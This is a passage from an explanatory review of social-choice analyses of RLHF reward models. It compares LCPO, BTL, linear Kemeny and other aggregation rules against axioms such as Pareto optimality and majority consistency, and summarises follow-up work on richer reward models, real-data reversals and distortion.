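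Under Copeland, one candidate can finish ahead of another in two separate groups of voters but behind when the groups are pooled, because Copeland scores ignore the size of each majority. The authors give an example with seven candidates, in which *a* finishes ahead of *b* by a score of 5 to 4 in a group of five voters and by 6 to 5 in a group of three. In the larger group, *b* loses to two other candidates by 3 votes to 2. Pooling the groups turns both losses into wins, and *b* finishes ahead of *a* by 6 to 5. With seven features, the authors can make every ranking of these candidates feasible, so LCPO gives the same results as Copeland.

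LCPO also does not protect an outvoted minority. In the six-candidate example, it ranks *a* first, as BTL does, although the fourth voter ranks *a* last. PO applies only where all voters agree, and the other axioms favor majorities.

The guarantees also assume that every voter's ranking is feasible. In the earlier example of three responses on a line, the reward depends linearly on length. If everyone prefers the medium response, then the long one, then the short one, no θ respects all the unanimous pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that in such a case LCPO cannot fill even the first position and returns nothing. They add that testing the assumption requires collecting complete rankings.

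The proofs also work under a weaker assumption, however. One voter with a feasible ranking is enough for LCPO to return an answer that satisfies PO. For majority consistency, at least one of the voters who put the favourite first must have a feasible ranking. These conditions seem much easier to meet with a large and varied group of annotators, though a developer still could not verify them from a few comparisons per person.

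Sparse data cause more trouble because LCPO needs the direction of each majority and the list of unanimous pairs, though it doesn't need complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate both by sampling voters' answers. Alternatively, they suggest fitting a parameter vector to each person's answers, using it to fill in the rest of that person's ranking, and running LCPO on the completed rankings. The second method brings back a statistical model of each person, along with any errors that model makes.

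A sample identifies majorities more reliably than unanimity. If 2% of people disagree with a preference, a sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of missing all of them, and LCPO would then enforce a unanimous preference that does not exist. Mistakes can also hide real unanimity. If 500 annotators hold the same preference but each has a 1% chance of clicking the wrong button, the chance of a unanimous record is under 1%. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that unanimous agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. A developer could treat 95% agreement as unanimous, but Theorem 4.3 does not cover that version of the rule, and sometimes no linear reward can satisfy two preferences that each have 95% support.

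*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests LCPO in its simulation of the six-candidate example with noisy answers. LCPO did not violate PO at any sample size, and it stopped violating PMC by 100 comparisons per pair. But at the simulation's noise level, about 38% of answers on the unanimous pair would contradict the unanimous preference, so five comparisons could not reliably have identified that pair. The simulation presumably supplied it to the rule. If so, the results show how LCPO performs when the unanimous pairs are known, but not how well a developer could find them.

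The authors describe their results as theoretical. They say their goal was to provide a framework for understanding and comparing rules, not to outperform existing RLHF methods. They do not show that a language model trained with LCPO would behave better.

### Other rules from the voting literature

The paper's appendix adapts two more voting rules to the linear setting. Linear Kemeny returns the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements, where each pair of candidates that a voter orders differently from the output counts as one disagreement. Leximax plurality fills positions as leximax Copeland does, but scores candidates by their number of first-place votes. The table shows what the authors prove, and a blank means they prove nothing.

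| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-based loss | Fails | Meets | | | |
| LCPO | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Linear Kemeny | Fails | Meets | Fails | | Meets |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | Meets | | Fails | | Fails |
| Leximax plurality | | | Meets | Meets | Meets |

Linear Kemeny satisfies separability because disagreements are summed across groups, so a ranking with the fewest in each of two groups also has the fewest when the groups are pooled. Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply to the rule, because its loss of 0 or 1 per comparison isn't convex. Even so, the rule fails PO, which means it can rank one option above another that everyone prefers.

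The authors' example has twenty candidates, seven features and six voters. The candidates form one pair and six groups of three. The order within the pair depends on whether θ₁ exceeds θ₂, the order within the first group on whether θ₂ exceeds θ₃, and so on to the last group, where it depends on whether θ₇ exceeds θ₁. No linear reward can satisfy all seven inequalities. Each voter violates a different one of the last six, and all six voters agree on the pair.

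Reversing a group of three adds fifteen disagreements with five voters and removes three with the sixth, a net increase of twelve. Reversing the pair adds only six, one per voter. Linear Kemeny therefore reverses the pair, the one preference that all the voters share. It also fails majority consistency, since all six voters rank the same candidate first and the rule puts it second.

Forcing linear Kemeny to respect unanimous pairs fixes this example, but the rule then violates separability. The authors show this by adding a second group of three voters, one of whom dissents on the pair. Each group on its own can yield the same ranking. Once the groups merge, the preference is no longer unanimous, so the constraint no longer applies and the rule reverses the pair, even though eight of the nine voters oppose the change.

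Leximax plurality has three ticks in the table, but it is a weak candidate for training reward models. Two responses that nobody ranks first both score zero, so a tie-break may reverse an order that every voter agrees on. The rule can also depart from a feasible majority ranking. If three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank *b*, *c*, *a* and two rank *c*, *b*, *a*, then majorities support the order *b*, *c*, *a*, but *a* comes first because it has the most first-place votes. LCPO is the only rule in the table that the authors prove meets both PO and PMC. They leave open which other combinations of axioms a linear rule can satisfy.

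## Do the results hold up beyond the original model, and who has built on them?

The proofs in the axioms paper assume linear rewards, voters with linear preferences and a complete set of comparisons. Reward models used in practice are more flexible, and real annotators' preferences may not be linear. Developers also care more about the finished language model than about the reward model used to train it.

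### Richer reward models

Halpern and colleagues call the linear model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, an analytically convenient special case, since developers often train the embedding along with the last layer. Hollender and Kraiczy test whether a more flexible reward model would respect unanimous voters. They keep the voters linear but allow the reward to be any polynomial up to a fixed degree, and prove that BTL and similar loss-based rules can still violate both PO and PMC.

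Their example has two features, *x* and *y*, and three voters. Two voters care only about *x* and the third only about *y*. All three agree on only one pair of candidates, *c*₁ at (0, 0) and *c*₀ at (δ, δ) for a tiny δ, where they prefer *c*₀. Among the other candidates, *y* falls faster than *x* rises. The reward −*x* − *y* therefore ranks them as the two-voter majority does, but it puts *c*₀ below *c*₁.

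With the chosen positions, −*x* − *y* gives the rewards that BTL would produce if each reward could be set freely, apart from a tie between *c*₀ and *c*₁. There are also enough candidates that no other polynomial of the permitted degree gives the same rewards. For a small enough δ, the best polynomial must stay close to −*x* − *y*, so it reverses the unanimous pair.

This takes 8 candidates for polynomials of degree two and 112 for degree ten. On any particular dataset, a developer could avoid violating unanimity by raising the degree, because a polynomial of high enough degree can assign any rewards to a finite set of responses, and BTL with unrestricted rewards respects unanimity. But the polynomial's rewards for new responses could then be almost anything.

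Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Such a network adds up functions that are each flat on one side of a line and change steadily on the other. PO can fail for any fixed number of these functions, as long as there are at least two and the network's parameters must stay within a suitable finite bound. The theorem covers only PO, but PMC also fails in the same example because two of the three voters share a ranking that the network could produce.

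The construction uses 27 candidates for a network with two hidden units and about 1.5 million for one with a hundred. Smaller examples may exist, but this one is weak evidence about wide networks trained on ordinary datasets. The authors conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers.

### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether better data could restore PO while the rewards stay linear. A linear voter compares two candidates only by the difference between their feature vectors. The direction of this difference determines which candidate the voter prefers, and its length affects how strongly the comparison influences the fit. In their ideal dataset, the differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. If at least two voters have parameter vectors pointing in different directions, BTL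 then satisfies PO for every possible pair, including pairs that nobody compared.

The proof relies on symmetry. For a θ of a given length, each voter's total penalty depends only on the angle between θ and that voter's vector, and a smaller angle means a smaller penalty. Suppose θ contradicts the voters on a direction they all favour. Rotating θ suitably towards that direction reduces its angle to every voter's vector. This lowers every voter's penalty, so the original θ was not the best.

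Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary with direction, and the paper includes a counterexample with two weighted voters. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the penalty. In the six-candidate example, this alone repairs the fit. The best parameter vector becomes about (0.58, 1.51), which ranks *c′* above *c*. But the repair fails if the developer double-counts the six comparisons among *a*, *a′*, *b* and *b′*, which all point in the same direction. The best vector then becomes about (0.78, 1.32), and *c* beats *c′* again.

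Covering the directions evenly is much harder, especially with hundreds of features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or, at worst, collecting more. They leave open how many comparisons a developer would need.

PMC fails even with the ideal dataset, but they doubt it is desirable there. Suppose 51% of voters have one parameter vector and 49% have another. PMC requires the output to follow the first vector completely, or the second completely if 2% of the voters switch sides. A developer might reasonably prefer an output between the two.

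They consider PO more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where such principles guide comparisons between responses. One voter might stand for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A handful of principles will agree far more often than hundreds of raters, and a higher reward for the less helpful and more toxic of two answers is hard to defend. PMC looks stranger here because, with a weight of 51% on helpfulness and 49% on harmlessness, it would make the reward ignore harmlessness whenever the two conflict.

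### Reversals in real data

None of these proofs shows how often reversals happen. Nasipuri and colleagues offer some evidence from real rankings, using a method that doesn't require voters to be linear. They give each candidate a small correction of its own on top of the linear reward:

$$r(c)=\langle\theta,\mathbf{x}_c\rangle+\varepsilon_c.$$

A single linear program finds the smallest total correction that puts every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order by a small margin. In the earlier example, with three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and θ = 1, a correction of 1.001 puts the medium response first, which no linear reward can do. If the majorities form a cycle, the authors drop some majority pairs but never a unanimous one.

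The corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a developer would have to score new responses with θ alone. The θ that needs the smallest corrections may do badly without them. In an example with four candidates, it reverses four of the six pairs, while another θ reverses only two. The second program therefore adds a penalty whenever the linear part alone falls short of the required margin.

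They tested both programs on data from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. They sampled 500 questions, giving 2,000 candidates, and described each one with 768 features. The table shows the errors of the linear part alone.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
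| Linear BTL | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Smallest corrections with added penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The percentages imply that about a quarter of the roughly 3,000 pairs were unanimous. BTL therefore reversed around 17 unanimous pairs and the best method around three. There were about as many features as unanimous pairs, so some linear reward could probably have matched all of them, which suggests BTL's reversals were avoidable.

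The comparison is less decisive than the table suggests. The authors score each method on the pairs they used to fit it, and they describe no test on held-out pairs. With 768 adjustable weights, a model can fit many of 3,000 comparisons without learning anything that applies to new statements. The gap on majority pairs is also large partly because the linear programs are fitted to get each majority right, while BTL is fitted to match the vote shares. Some of BTL's errors may also come from limits on the fit, which ran for at most 100 iterations with every parameter kept between −1 and 1, whereas the theorem in the axioms paper concerns the true, unrestricted optimum.

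With fewer features, BTL did better on unanimity than either program. When the authors compressed the features to 150, BTL reversed 8.34% of unanimous pairs, against 9.26% for their best method. With 500 features, BTL reversed 3.34% and their best method 5.07%. This is probably because their programs treat a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote alike, whereas BTL gives unanimous pairs more weight. Their best method still reversed fewer of the pairs with a non-unanimous majority than BTL did.

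So a BTL fit reverses some unanimous preferences of real people, at least in groups of five. It is harder to tell how many of these reversals the theorem explains, because these voters' preferences may not be linear in the features, and with only 150 features there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference.

### From the reward model to the finished model

Another possible defence of RLHF is that developers don't use it quite as the theorem assumes. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examine the contrast between its practical success and its problems with social-choice axioms. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Xiao's team weights the BTL loss by which side has the majority. This implements the Copeland rule and, with unrestricted rewards, satisfies both PO and PMC. With linear rewards it still fails PO, like every other rule based only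 on majorities. If only one person judges each pair, there is no majority to use.

A correct reward model doesn't by itself determine how the finished language model behaves, which Halpern and colleagues stress is what matters in the end. Training only shifts the original model's odds. Suppose everyone prefers *a* to *b* and the reward of *a* is 0.5 higher, but the original model writes *b* a hundred times as often. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of *a* by about 12, so the finished model still writes *b* about eight times as often.

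Strong training can also magnify a small error. The reversed gap in the six-candidate example matters little when β is 5, but changes the odds by a factor of nearly 30 when β is 50.

Nash learning from human feedback, one alternative in the survey, skips the reward model. Developers train a language model so that no rival model's responses would win more than half of the comparisons against its own. If three voters' majorities form a cycle through *a*, *b* and *c*, each by two votes to one, the solution gives each response a probability of one third, provided there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. A reward model would have to contradict at least one majority or score all three responses equally.

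Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep the linear preferences of the axioms paper but judge the behaviour of the deployed model. They summarise this behaviour in an impact vector. For each choice between two options, they subtract one half from the model's probability of choosing the first, then multiply the result by the first option's features minus the second's. The impact vector is the average of these products over all the choices. Its inner product with a person's parameter vector gives that person's welfare gain compared with choosing at random.

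Total welfare is then a linear function of the impact vector, which makes it fairly easy to maximise while limiting how much any person or group may lose. LCPO does not limit these losses, but it needs only rankings, while this approach also requires the developer to know how strongly people feel.

### Judging rules by welfare

In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge and colleagues also turn from axioms to welfare, though their rules see only rankings. They measure a rule's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total utility and the total utility of the rule's choice:

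$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{utilities that fit the rankings}}\frac{\text{total utility of the best candidate}}{\text{expected total utility of the chosen candidate}}.$$

Suppose 51 voters give *a* a utility of 0.51 and *b* a utility of 0.49, while 49 voters give *a* 0 and *b* 1. The total utility is about 26 for *a* and 74 for *b*. A rule that follows the majority, as PMC requires and LCPO does, picks *a*, which yields only about a third of the total utility that *b* would.

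The finite bounds depend on the assumptions that all features and voter weights are non-negative, that each list adds up to one, and that every voter's weights are a non-negative combination of the candidates' feature vectors. These assumptions are more restrictive than those in the axioms paper and exclude, for instance, the fourth voter in the six-candidate example. The rules also choose a single winner instead of producing a reward function.

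Their deterministic rule, maximum coordinate plurality, shortlists the candidate with the highest value on each of the *d* features. From this shortlist of at most *d* candidates, it picks the one with the most first-place votes. Every voter puts a weight of at least 1/*d* on some feature, and the candidate shortlisted for that feature must have a value of at least 1/*d* on it. Each voter therefore gets a utility of at least 1/*d*² from their favourite on the shortlist. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/*d* of the voters, so its average utility is at least 1/*d*³. No voter's utility can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most *d*³. No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below the order of *d*².

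Randomising gives a much lower bound on distortion. Half the time, the linear stable lottery rule draws from a mixture of candidates that guarantees every voter an expected utility of at least 1/*d*. Otherwise, it picks a random member of a committee of √*d* candidates, which is itself drawn at random so that, for any candidate outside it, few voters on average prefer that candidate to every member. The rule's distortion is at most 2√*d*, and no randomised rule can improve on the order of √*d*. With 10 features, the bound is about 6.3 for the lottery, compared with 1,000 for the deterministic rule.

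Neither bound depends on the number of candidates. This is their main advantage for language models, which have practically endless possible responses. The worst case for ordinary plurality, by contrast, grows with the numbers of candidates and voters. The bounds are still loose for realistic embeddings, since 2√*d* is about 55 with 768 features.

The experiments tested the rules on two datasets. One was MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings, which supplied 20 samples for each number of features. Each sample had 100 voters and 25 films. The other dataset had 100 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. For comparison, the experiments included the rule with the lowest possible distortion for each set of rankings. It necessarily beat the others, and its advantage seemed to grow with the number of features.

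The worst-case distortion for the observed rankings fell as the number of features rose, even though the theoretical lower bounds rise. Plurality also did well on welfare measured with the utilities behind the rankings. The pathological cases behind the bounds may therefore be uncommon, at least for choosing films and opinion statements. The experiments did not involve training a language model.

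### Who has taken up the work

The axioms paper appeared alongside wider calls to use social choice in alignment. Hollender and Kraiczy cite two 2024 position papers, one by Conitzer and colleagues and one by Dai and Fleisig, that argue for using social choice to examine RLHF. Ge and her co-authors had been working on their paper since September 2023, so it was probably not a response to either.

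Some of the follow-up work comes from the original authors. The survey by Halpern and colleagues has six authors, four of whom also co-wrote the axioms paper, and one of those four, Procaccia, also co-wrote the impact-vector paper. The survey is a good guide to the field, but this overlap makes it weak evidence of outside interest. Better evidence comes from Hollender and Kraiczy, who worked in Munich and Oxford, and from the three Indian researchers behind the linear programs, since none of the five was among the original seven authors.

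The survey discusses the PO failure alongside other problems with BTL, including its sensitivity to near-copies. Even with unrestricted rewards, adding a paraphrase of one response can change the rewards of unrelated responses. Procaccia and two colleagues fix this by giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, although the result depends on how the developer measures similarity.

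The survey also covers Ge's 2026 work on how many comparisons each annotator should make. If each makes only one, a population that is indifferent between two responses can look the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preferences in the population.

There is little sign of use in industry. Halpern now works at Google Research, but neither the survey nor the papers by Hollender and Kraiczy and by Nasipuri and colleagues report an AI developer training a model with LCPO. Many developers use majority labels, which resemble the axioms paper's majority-based loss, but the practice predates the paper, since the survey cites examples from as early as 2020. Wojtowicz and colleagues write that it remains unclear what should replace RLHF.
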